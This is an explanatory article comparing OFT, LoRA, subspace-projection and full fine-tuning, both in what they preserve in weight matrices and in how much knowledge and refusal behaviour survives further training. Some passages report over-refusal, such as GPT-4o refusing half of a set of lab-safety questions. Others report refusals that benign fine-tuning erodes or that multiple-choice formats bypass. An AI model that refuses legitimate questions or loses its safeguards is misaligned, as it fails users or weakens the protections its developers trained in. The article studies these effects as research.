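# Orthogonal fine-tuning and other limits on weight change: keeping a model's knowledge while changing its behaviour

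## What fine-tuning changes, and the methods that limit it

Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) is a method of further training an already trained neural network by rotating each of its weight matrices without stretching or bending them. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* to adapt image generators, and researchers have since applied it to large language models. Developers fine-tune language models largely to change how they behave, for instance so that they answer a question instead of continuing the text, or refuse requests that could get someone hurt. The same training can damage what a model already knew. OFT appeals to people who want to avoid this damage because rotation preserves much of the network's original structure.

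### Weights, neurons and the stages of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a neural network made of stacked layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The strength of each connection in the network is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes.

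The weights of one layer form a table called the weight matrix. OFT is easiest to follow if we read this matrix as a set of vectors, called neurons, with one for each of the layer's outputs. (Many texts use "neuron" for the processing node itself.) To compute the output zᵢ, the layer multiplies each entry of the neuron wᵢ by the matching entry of the input x and adds up the products, which is written zᵢ = wᵢ · x. Doubling a neuron's length doubles its output. For inputs of a given length, the output is largest when the input points in the same direction as the neuron. Two neurons with a small angle between them therefore respond to much the same inputs.

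In pretraining, developers train a network on an enormous amount of text for weeks or months, and it acquires broad knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. It had the relevant knowledge but lacked the behaviour of answering and then stopping.

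Post-training teaches the model such habits. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example answers and train it to reproduce them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the model need not write new answers during DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Lambert's rough division, SFT teaches formatting and the basics of following instructions, preference training teaches style and subtler human preferences, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers improves performance in fields such as mathematics.

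Safety training is a modest part of fine-tuning. The recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, of which 150,000 (about 7%) were safety examples, and then 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 (about 10%) were for safety. Any tendency to refuse in the finished model comes in large part from these examples.

### What each method holds fixed

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning differ in what the model learns from, while full fine-tuning, LoRA and OFT differ in which weight changes they allow. A developer can combine almost any learning signal with any of these three methods.

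Full fine-tuning can change every weight. In practice, developers take small steps, and Qiu and colleagues point out that this implicitly keeps the weights close to their starting values, measured by straight-line distance. It limits how far the weights move but not in which direction.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds to each matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. The width of the thin matrices sets the rank, the number of independent directions in which the change can act. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has nearly 17 million entries, but a LoRA of rank 8 trains only about 65,000 numbers. LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its size, and the lengths of the neurons and the angles between them can all shift. Some variants add a subspace projection, which removes the parts of the change that lie in directions judged important for something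 the developer wants to keep.

OFT also freezes the original matrix but multiplies it by a trained rotation, the same for every neuron in the layer. The rotation changes the neurons' directions but keeps their lengths and the angles between them, much as tilting an umbrella moves all its ribs together. The layer's outputs change because the neurons now point in different directions relative to the input. Two measures common in the literature stay the same. Hyperspherical energy measures how evenly a layer's neurons spread over the possible directions, and depends only on the angles between them. The spectrum, the list of a matrix's singular values, gives how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along each of its principal directions. Hugging Face's *OFT* documentation, part of a widely used library, describes building rotations from small blocks to reduce the number of trainable parameters,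 and a faster version that is only approximately a rotation.

A KL penalty constrains a model's outputs but not its weights. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the penalty grows during training as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a high penalty coefficient keeps the model close to the reference, while a low one lets it optimize more aggressively for reward. The penalty applies directly only to the prompts and answers that come up in training.

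### Knowledge, skill, format and disposition

A model can fail a question about household chemicals in at least four ways. It may lack the knowledge that bleach and an acidic cleaner together give off a toxic gas. It may have that knowledge but lack the skill to use it, for example to work out which products in a cleaning cupboard to store apart. It may write a sound paragraph but leave out the single letter the examiner wanted on the last line, which is a failure of format. Or it may refuse to answer because the question mentions a poisonous gas.

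Whether the model tends to refuse is a disposition, a stable tendency to respond in a certain way. AI evaluation researchers often use "propensity" to mean much the same thing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Dispositions also need to be scored differently from knowledge. Knowing more chemistry never lowers an exam result, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models success as highest when a tendency falls within a band, with too much as harmful as too little. Refusal fits this pattern well. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, treats a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing as misaligned in opposite directions. The model in the example should explain the hazard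 to a worried parent and decline to help somebody who wants to gas a neighbour.

A benchmark score can fall because of any of the four, and the score alone does not show which. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, separates knowledge from skill by asking each question twice, the second time with the relevant rule supplied. Of 3,398 pairs of model and question, 20.1% were wrong only when the model had to recall the rule, and 2.4% were wrong even with the rule supplied. An earlier version had counted 168 failures of the second type. That number fell to 77 once the test listed the permitted answers. The models may have known the answer but worded it differently, or the list may have made guessing easier. Errors of knowledge and errors of skill are also hard to tell apart. When *JFinBench* (2026) sorted models' errors on Japanese financial exams by cause, a check of 30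 labels found four disagreements, all over whether the model had lacked a fact or reasoned badly from it.

A change in answer format alone can move a test score substantially. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual model that gained about 35 points on a mathematics test through reinforcement learning. The share of answers placed inside the required box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The change in boxing accounts for about 95% of the gain. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so we don't know how many were correct. A fine-tune that made a model stop boxing its answers would lower the score by as much, and a reader who saw only the score would mistake the drop for forgetting.

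Fine-tuning results also vary by chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one LoRA configuration three times on the same Greek data, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76 and one scored 68.7. The low run skipped the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. It also did much worse on logic. The paper attributes swings of that kind to a shift in the default answer from "true" to "unknown", which is closer to a change in disposition than a loss of ability. Because of this variation, a gap of a few points between two fine-tuning methods, each run once, is weak evidence that the methods differ.

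Scoring rules add to the confusion, because the same outputs can look like a collapse in performance under one rule and no change under another. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes refusals and unreadable answers from its scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong, and its software at first failed to read 98% of one small model's answers in Korean, compared with 13% in English.

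Refusals lower scores too. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o refused half of the questions on laboratory safety. Multiple-choice tests, however, can hide a model's tendency to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gave two models questions on hazardous knowledge, 408 of them about chemistry, in both open and multiple-choice form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and they chose the right letter about as often on questions they had mostly refused in open form as on those they had never refused. A multiple-choice score of this kind therefore measures knowledge and reflects almost nothing about refusal. Knowledge and refusal also vary separately across models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models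 with high scores for hazardous chemical knowledge had refusal rates from below 0.4 to about 0.9.

Forgetting usually means a fall in performance on tasks the fine-tuning was not about. This fall can have several causes, and even when a model really fails to produce a fact, it may still hold that fact. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps and finished near 20%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and its accuracy on the other half returned to 96%. The model had kept the facts but lost its way of applying them to the task. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues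 (2026) propose a mechanism. Training on new facts can push the internal representations of all the old ones in a common direction, which hides them but preserves their positions relative to one another. A slower process permanently erases individual facts, and accuracy measured at a single moment cannot distinguish hidden facts from erased ones.

### Two questions about limits on weight change

It is unclear whether limiting the geometry of weight change lets a model change its behaviour without losing knowledge. Qiu and colleagues built OFT on the hypothesis that the angles between neurons are crucial to how a network represents what it knows. An exact rotation cannot change those angles, but as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) rightly notes, this does not show that keeping the angles is what keeps the knowledge.

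To show that rotation helps a model keep its knowledge, a study would have to compare models that learned the new behaviour equally well, since an unchanged model would retain everything. The rotated model should retain more than those trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning on tests that distinguish lost facts from lost formatting, preferably after a brief retraining of the kind Zheng and colleagues used. The study would also need a control that uses the same multiplication without requiring it to be a rotation. If the control retains as much, rotation isn't the cause. On image models, the two published controls disagree. Qiu and colleagues found that their model no longer produced realistic pictures without the requirement, while Bini and colleagues (2024), in *ETHER*, found no significant difference and concluded that how far the weights move matters more.

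Benchmarks for language models seldom show clearly what fine-tuning has changed. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning methods, including OFT, using a general score that averages tests of instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. A fall in that score could come from changes in format, knowledge or skill. The comparison includes no safety tests.

The other question is whether alignment under such a limit is sturdier or shallower. Alignment here means the dispositions developers want, such as refusing dangerous requests. It is shallow when it rests on a small change to the model, such as a change in the first few words of its answers. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), those words largely control the rest of the answer, so a little further training can undo the behaviour,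 and 50 to 100 examples are often enough to restore a task ability lost in this way. Reversal is the loss of a trained disposition through later training, intended or not.

The question covers two situations. In the first, a developer trains new alignment into a model under the limit, as *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does by running DPO on a rotation. In the second, the model is already aligned, and a later user fine-tunes it under the limit for a harmless purpose, such as summarising medical notes, and hopes the refusals survive. The answer may differ between the two, because a limit that prevents deep change would protect existing refusals but could also leave newly trained ones shallow.

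A good test of how well OFT preserves newly trained alignment would be to train several copies of a model to the same level of refusal, using OFT, LoRA, full fine-tuning and a KL penalty, and then give them all the same further training. The more examples or steps the OFT copy takes to lose its refusals compared with the others, the more robust its alignment is. It would also count in favour of OFT if the refusals carried over to phrasings and situations absent from training.

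To compare how well different limits preserve a model's existing alignment, researchers can train copies of one aligned model on the same harmless task, each under a different limit, until all perform it equally well. They can then measure how often each copy still refuses dangerous requests and whether it has begun to refuse innocent ones. Testing retained knowledge is not enough, because a model may keep its knowledge and still answer dangerous requests it once refused. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models refused less after ordinary fine-tuning, although their internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

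## What rotating a weight matrix preserves, and what it leaves free

If OFT protects knowledge or refusals better than LoRA does, the reason should lie in what a rotation keeps fixed, which a few lines of algebra can show without an experiment. The algebra proves that OFT preserves several properties of a layer's weights exactly, but it doesn't prove that OFT preserves the model's knowledge.

### Lengths, angles and spectrum

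Write the original weight matrix as W₀, with one neuron in each column, so that W₀ = [w₁, …, wₙ] and every neuron is a list of d numbers. The dot products zᵢ = wᵢ · x that make up the layer's output then combine into z = W₀ᵀx. The raised T marks the transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. In the original OFT paper, Qiu and colleagues replace W₀ with

W = R W₀, where RᵀR = I.

R is a d × d matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The condition RᵀR = I makes R orthogonal, so R is either a rotation or a reflection. Training starts from the unmodified model, with R = I.

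The guarantees come from the dot products between neurons. The matrix WᵀW lists all of them, and the rotation cancels out of it:

WᵀW = (R W₀)ᵀ(R W₀) = W₀ᵀ RᵀR W₀ = W₀ᵀW₀.

A neuron's dot product with itself is the square of its length, so every length stays the same. The dot product of two neurons, divided by the product of their lengths, is the cosine of the angle between them, so every angle stays the same too. The nonzero singular values of W are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀW, so the singular values cannot change either.

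Fixed angles also fix the hyperspherical energy. If ŵᵢ is the i-th neuron scaled to length 1, the energy of a layer is

HE(W) = Σ 1 / ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i ≠ j.

Neurons that are close together contribute large terms to the energy, so evenly spread neurons have low energy. Qiu and colleagues aimed to keep this energy at its pretrained value. Applying the same rotation to every neuron preserves more than the energy, because it keeps the angle between each pair of neurons fixed, and many different sets of angles can give the same energy.

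Because (R W₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx), rotating the neurons gives the same result as rotating the input the opposite way and feeding it to the frozen layer. For inputs of a given length, the layer can therefore produce exactly the same set of outputs as before, but the rotation changes which inputs produce which outputs.

*Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this second reading to reduce the computation and memory that OFT needs. Its version, OFTv2, rotates the input and never computes the rotated weight matrix during training. For a single input, this reduces the work from the order of nd² operations to nd + d². On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, OFTv2 needed a third of the original method's memory.

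### How training keeps R a rotation

Ordinary training steps would soon push R away from orthogonality. OFT therefore trains another matrix, Q, and computes R from it with a formula called the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Qᵀ = −Q.

A matrix with Qᵀ = −Q is skew-symmetric. Its diagonal is zero, and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above. Transposing R swaps I + Q with I − Q, and since these two matrices can be multiplied in either order, RᵀR simplifies to the identity. Training can therefore set the entries above the diagonal to any values, and R remains a rotation. In two dimensions, Q contains a single free number t, and R turns the plane by 2 arctan(t). A t of about 0.044 gives 5 degrees, and a t of 1 gives 90 degrees. The formula never produces a reflection, but according to Qiu and colleagues, this restriction makes no difference to performance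 in practice.

A full rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or nearly 8.4 million for neurons with 4,096 entries. To reduce this number, OFT usually divides the entries of every neuron into groups of b and gives each group its own small rotation. R then consists of small blocks along the diagonal and has d(b − 1)/2 free parameters. With blocks of 32, the default in the Hugging Face library, there are 63,488, slightly fewer than a LoRA of rank 8 would train on a square matrix of this size.

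Blocks also add a constraint unrelated to the theory. Each block preserves lengths within its own group of entries, so a neuron cannot shift length from one group to another. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization*, object that grouping entries by their position in the list makes no sense. Their method, BOFT, instead multiplies several sparse rotations in a pattern taken from the fast Fourier transform. The first mixes entries in pairs, the next mixes across pairs, and so on until each entry can influence every other. For 4,096 entries, this takes twelve factors made of 2 × 2 rotations, with 24,576 free numbers in total. When Liu and colleagues approximated random rotations in 512 dimensions, nine such factors with 2,304 free numbers came closer than a single set of 16 × 16 blocks with 3,840.

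Other variants assemble the orthogonal matrix from different parts:

- Householder reflections. Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, multiply r mirror reflections of the form I − 2uuᵀ, where u is a vector of length 1. Their method, HRA, trains only the r vectors.
- Givens rotations. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Quasi-Orthogonal Fine-Tuning via Givens Rotation*, multiply d − 1 rotations, each of which turns two coordinates and has one trainable angle.

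Ma and colleagues prove that d − 1 Givens rotations can carry any one vector to any other of the same length. They also state that d − 1 angles can express any rotation, which the theorem does not show. A layer has many neurons, and a rotation that carries one neuron's weight vector to its target may not carry the others to theirs. In three dimensions, a rotation has three degrees of freedom, so two angles cannot express every rotation.

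OFTv2 can also run faster by approximating the inverse in the Cayley formula with the first few terms of the series I + Q + Q² + …, which converges as long as R rotates every direction by less than 90 degrees. The Hugging Face library computes the exact inverse by default, but Hugging Face recommends the approximation for speed.

In *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the approximate matrices' orthogonality defect, the size of RᵀR − I, which is zero for an exact rotation. Across 5,184 trained blocks at OFTv2's default setting, the defect ranged from 0.00000013 to 0.014. Even the largest defect lengthens a vector by at most 0.7%, so the guarantees still hold for most purposes. Adding terms does not reliably reduce the defect. On all three tasks they compared, the default had a larger defect than a setting with one fewer multiplication, because the leading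 errors happen to cancel in the shorter version.

Zhao and colleagues also propose RTOFT, a method that needs less computation. It lets the matrix drift slightly from an exact rotation during training and replaces it with the nearest one whenever the drift reaches a chosen limit. At the limit they recommend, the matrix stretches no vector by more than half a percent.

### Two neurons, turned by 5 degrees and by 90

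Suppose a layer has two neurons, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. For the input (1, 0), the neurons' outputs are 1 and 0.6.

A rotation by 5 degrees moves the neurons to (0.996, 0.087) and (0.528, 0.849). The outputs become 0.996 and 0.528, so a later layer would receive nearly the same signal as before. A rotation by 90 degrees moves the neurons to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the outputs become 0 and −0.8. The neuron that responded most strongly to this input no longer responds, and the other's output has changed sign. If the model's answer to some question depended on this layer's response to (1, 0), that answer would probably be lost. Yet both neurons still have length 1 and are still 53 degrees apart, and the energy and spectrum are unchanged. Both rotations satisfy the OFT constraint, so the constraint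 alone cannot guarantee that any knowledge survives.

The two cases differ in how far the weights move. When a vector turns by an angle θ, its tip travels a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2) times its length. Both neurons here turn by the same angle, so the whole matrix changes by the same fraction:

‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖ = 2 sin(θ/2).

In two dimensions, rotating a weight matrix by 5 degrees produces a change 0.087 times the size of the original matrix. At 60 degrees the change is as large as the original, and at 90 degrees it is 1.41 times as large. In higher dimensions a rotation can turn different planes by different angles, and the largest angle sets an upper limit on the relative size of the change.

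Yuan and colleagues write that preserving the angles guarantees a bounded discrepancy between the old model and the new one. This is correct for each layer's weights, but the bound is loose. The size of the change, as a fraction of the size of the original weights, can reach 2, which happens when a half turn reverses every neuron's weight vector. OFT therefore keeps the weights close to their starting point only if something else limits the change, such as a small learning rate or a short training run. Qiu and colleagues offer a variant, constrained OFT, that limits the size of R − I. In two dimensions, a limit of 0.087 would cap the turn at 5 degrees.

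OFT also usually changes a weight matrix in more directions than LoRA does. The update is W − W₀ = (R − I)W₀, and the Cayley formula gives R − I = 2Q(I − Q)⁻¹, so R − I has the same rank as Q. A skew-symmetric matrix with an even number of rows almost always has full rank once training moves its entries away from zero. With blocks of 32, an OFT update to a square matrix with 4,096 rows will typically act in all 4,096 directions, while a rank-8 LoRA update acts in eight.

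A rank-8 LoRA leaves the layer's response unchanged for every input in a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions, while a typical OFT update changes the response to nearly every input, if only slightly. LoRA's unchanged subspace doesn't guarantee that knowledge is preserved, though, because training determines the eight input directions that the update affects, and much of the model's knowledge may well depend on them.

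Unlike orthogonal methods that make high-rank changes, HRA changes the weights in at most r directions, where r is the number of reflections it chains together. This is because the product of r reflections equals the identity plus a matrix of rank at most r. Yuan and colleagues point out that HRA is a form of LoRA as well as an orthogonal method.

### Rotating on the other side, or on both

The effect of a rotation depends on which side of W₀ it multiplies. OFT multiplies on the left, which rotates each neuron's weight vector without mixing neurons. Multiplying on the right, W = W₀P, makes each new neuron a weighted sum of the old ones.

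Suppose P is a 45-degree rotation and the neurons are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The new neurons are (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57), which have lengths 1.26 and 0.63 and are at right angles. The singular values are 1.26 and 0.63 both before and after the rotation, but hyperspherical energy falls from 2.24 to 1.41. A rotation on the right preserves the singular values but not the lengths, the angles or the energy, and the same is true of rotating on both sides at once.

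In *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) introduce POET, a way of training language models from scratch. It freezes a random matrix W₀ and learns a rotation on each side, giving R W₀ P. They say they fix the spectrum rather than the energy because fixing the energy would be too restrictive for pretraining. They add that a POET layer's energy stays low if W₀ is random in the usual way, because rotating such a matrix gives a statistically equivalent random matrix. This argument does not carry over to fine-tuning, because a pretrained matrix is not random.

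Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues (2025), in *HOFT*, apply a similar two-sided product to pretrained weights. They say that this preserves hyperspherical energy, which they equate with leaving the singular values unchanged. The 45-degree example shows that this is wrong under Qiu and colleagues' (2023) definition of energy. They are right, however, that a single rotation cannot reach every matrix with a given spectrum. This also explains why HOFT, which gives up the fixed angles, is more flexible than OFT. Good results with HOFT are therefore not evidence that fixed angles protect knowledge.

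A weight matrix's spectrum can change even when its energy stays fixed. Qiu and colleagues' rescaled variant of OFT, for example, multiplies each neuron by a trainable positive number after the rotation. This changes the neurons' lengths and the matrix's spectrum, but not the angles between neurons or the energy.

Two further methods rotate only part of the matrix. *Spectral Adapter* (2024) rotates the leading singular vectors on both sides, which again keeps the singular values but not the angles between neurons. *Memory-Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the leading part of W₀ into two thin factors, A and B, and puts a small rotation R between them, giving A R B. Wu and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case, this preserves the angles between neurons only if RᵀAᵀA R = AᵀA. An earlier way of splitting the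 matrix breaks this condition. They meet it by choosing an A whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Strict orthogonality limited how well the model adapted, so they then add two sets of trainable scaling factors, and the angles are no longer guaranteed to stay exactly the same.

### Do the angles hold the knowledge?

OFT rests on the premise that the angles between neurons hold a network's knowledge, which Qiu and colleagues supported with evidence from images. Earlier research had found that differences in the angle of image features track differences in meaning, and that networks whose neurons all have length 1 perform about as well as ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, trained on photographs of flowers. The trained network still reproduced the flowers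 almost perfectly when they kept only the angle between each neuron and its input, but it reproduced nothing useful when they kept only the magnitudes.

But that experiment is about the angle between a neuron and its input, which OFT changes. It is good evidence for the claim Qiu and colleagues used it to support, that turning neurons is an effective way to alter what a picture shows. For preserving the angles between neurons, they relied on studies of hyperspherical energy, which had linked low energy to better performance of image classifiers on new pictures. Those studies concerned the benefit of spreading neurons out and did not test whether a trained network loses knowledge when the angles between its neurons change. OFT also does not lower the energy.

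Training from scratch by rotation alone is harder to reconcile with the premise. Qiu and colleagues explain in the POET paper that researchers have trained networks by freezing random neurons and learning only a shared rotation for each layer. Training leaves the random angles between the neurons in each layer unchanged, so whatever those layers have learned must lie in the rotations. An OFT update could then return each layer to its random starting weights by applying the inverse rotation, which would erase everything the layers had learned without changing any of those angles.

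During POET training, each learned rotation turned a fixed test vector by roughly 50 degrees, then kept it at about that angle while the model continued to improve. POET also pretrained language models better than one-sided rotation with the same number of trainable parameters. A layer's angles may therefore affect how well it can learn, even if the learned content is not stored in them.

The premise that the angles within a layer hold the knowledge is harder to meet in a network of many layers. A neuron is useful because it responds to a particular pattern in the signal from earlier layers. For the premise to hold, either the fit between a layer and the earlier ones must matter little, or the rotations in different layers must compensate for one another. OFT trains a separate rotation for each weight matrix, and nothing in the method coordinates them. Small turns can also add up. In a chain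 of 32 layers that simply pass a vector along, a 5-degree turn in the same plane at each layer would leave the vector 160 degrees from its original direction. Real networks are not such chains, but the example shows why preserving the angles within each layer does not guarantee that the whole network keeps its knowledge.

The attention mechanism, which determines how much one token influences another in a language model, shows the difficulty within a single layer. One matrix, W_Q, turns the first token's vector x into a query, and another, W_K, turns the second token's vector y into a key. The attention score is the dot product of the query and key, xᵀ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)y, so it depends on the product of the two matrices. Rotating the matrices separately preserves the angles inside each one but generally changes their product, and therefore the scores.

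Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B twice with their approximate update, restoring exact orthogonality once per epoch in the first run and never in the second. The model lost 2.53 points on PEFT-Arena's measure of general capability in the first run and 13.35 in the second. They then took the model from the second run and replaced each trained matrix with the nearest exact rotation. This restored the pretrained lengths, angles and spectrum of the adapted layers but recovered only 0.24 of the 13.35 lost points, so intact angles were clearly not enough to retain the model's capabilities.

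The experiment supports staying close to a rotation throughout training, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the benefit. It cannot establish that the angles are the reason, because each return to a rotation also resets the trainable matrix to zero, which alters training in other ways. The general score also reflects skill and format as well as knowledge.

Ma and colleagues accept the premise but see a drawback. If angles between neurons encode how concepts relate, a model tuned with those angles fixed cannot learn that two concepts relate differently in a new field. Their second method, qGOFT, therefore lets lengths and angles shift a little and penalises large departures from orthogonality. The same reasoning applies to dispositions. A new habit of refusing might require a layer to separate two kinds of request that it used to treat alike. A rotation can do this only by turning the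 neurons towards directions along which the inputs already differ.

A rotation cannot merge two distinct neurons into one or shrink a neuron to nothing. It also preserves the largest singular value, which limits how much a layer can amplify any input. Liu and colleagues connect this last property with stable training. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning rules out such changes, so these are advantages of OFT and may be why it does well in some comparisons. However, a rotation can still change the layer's response to any particular input.

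### Protecting a subspace instead

Several methods with "orthogonal" in their names do protect the response to particular inputs. They use the word in its other sense, of directions at right angles, and they do not rotate anything. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, begin with the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix. It breaks the layer's action into separate channels, each of which takes one input direction vᵢ, scales it by a singular value σᵢ and sends it to one output direction uᵢ. Xiong and Xie assume that the essential knowledge lies in the k channels with the largest singular values. They train an ordinary LoRA but strip from its update everything that involves those channels:

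ΔW = (I − U_k U_kᵀ) B A (I − V_k V_kᵀ).

Here U_k and V_k contain the k leading output and input directions, and the matrix multiplies the input without a transpose. The right-hand bracket turns each protected vᵢ into zero, so the new matrix still maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. The left-hand bracket prevents the update from adding to a protected output direction, whatever the input. Xiong and Xie show that both brackets are necessary. With only the left-hand one, the update could still change the layer's response to a protected input.

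In the two-neuron layer, both neurons respond with 0.894 to the leading input direction, (0.894, 0.447). If k is 1, OPLoRA keeps that response whatever the training data, while a 90-degree OFT rotation would change the responses to 0.447 and −0.447. However, OPLoRA does not preserve the angle between the neurons. It could raise the second singular value from 0.63 to 1.26, which would widen the angle from 53 to 90 degrees.

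OPLoRA's guarantee covers only k directions, and Xiong and Xie tested k = 16 and k = 128. In a layer with 4,096 input directions, 128 is about 3% of them, although these are the ones the layer amplifies most. Training can still make other channels stronger than the protected ones, and updates in earlier layers can change the signal that reaches a protected channel.

In practice, the update also leaks slightly into the protected directions, because Xiong and Xie compute the channels with a fast approximate algorithm. In the layer they examined, 0.3% of the update's squared size fell within the 128 protected output directions, and less than 0.0014% fell within the top 64.

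Like OFT, OPLoRA rests on an assumption about where knowledge is stored, but a different one. That assumption could fail for a rare fact, which might depend heavily on a direction the layer amplifies only weakly. OPLoRA's advantage is that it guarantees what a layer does with specified inputs, which is closer to what people mean by keeping knowledge than preserving a set of angles is.

The table sets out what each method fixes in the layers it trains. The entries for OFT and OPLoRA assume exact arithmetic.

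| Method | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| OFT | Neuron lengths, angles between neurons, hyperspherical energy, spectrum | Neuron directions relative to the input; the size of the turn; usually the rank of the change |
| LoRA of rank r | The rank of the change, at most r; the response to inputs outside r directions that training selects | The size of the change; lengths, angles, energy and spectrum |
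| Subspace projection (OPLoRA) | The response to k leading input directions, with their singular values and output directions | The response to other inputs; lengths, angles and energy; the rest of the spectrum |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing | Every weight |
| KL penalty | Nothing exactly; it makes departures from the reference model's output probabilities costly on training prompts | The weights, unless the developer adds another limit; outputs on other prompts |

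## Benchmark comparisons: how much each method forgets

Fixed angles do not guarantee that a model keeps its knowledge, so the case for OFT depends on experiments. Researchers usually train copies of one model with different methods, then score each copy on the new task and on tasks the training did not cover.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Researchers first compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, and the results depended heavily on the set-up. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text in some runs and a smaller set of questions with answers in others. They measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size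 of each training step, separately for each method.

In programming, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the test problems and LoRA of rank 256 solved 22.4%. On the general tests, full fine-tuning scored 54.5% and LoRA 61.7%. When the training data was questions and answers instead, LoRA of rank 256 solved as many problems as full fine-tuning (about half) and still forgot less.

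After training on raw mathematical text, by contrast, full fine-tuning reached 29.3% on grade-school problems and LoRA only 20.3%, while their general scores were almost equal, at 61.3% and 61.6%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. They also found that raising LoRA's rank makes it learn more and forget more.

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a study that uses one rate for both probably puts one of them at a disadvantage. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, an older, much smaller language model, on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 under LoRA. But both methods used the same low learning rate,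 and the LoRA models finished less accurate overall (59.5% against 64.5%), so they had less to forget. Forgetting was nearly as low when all of BERT was frozen and only a classifier on top of it was trained, as one would expect if LoRA reduces forgetting by changing the model little.

### Intruder dimensions

To rule out this explanation, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared models that had learned equally well in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six classification tasks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in accuracy but still forgot less. They measured forgetting by how well the model predicted missing words in text similar to its pretraining data.

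Shuttleworth and colleagues then compared the weights channel by channel, using the singular value decomposition, which OPLoRA also uses. In matrices trained with LoRA, some of the strongest channels pointed in directions unlike any in the original matrix. They call these channels intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one among a matrix's ten strongest channels.

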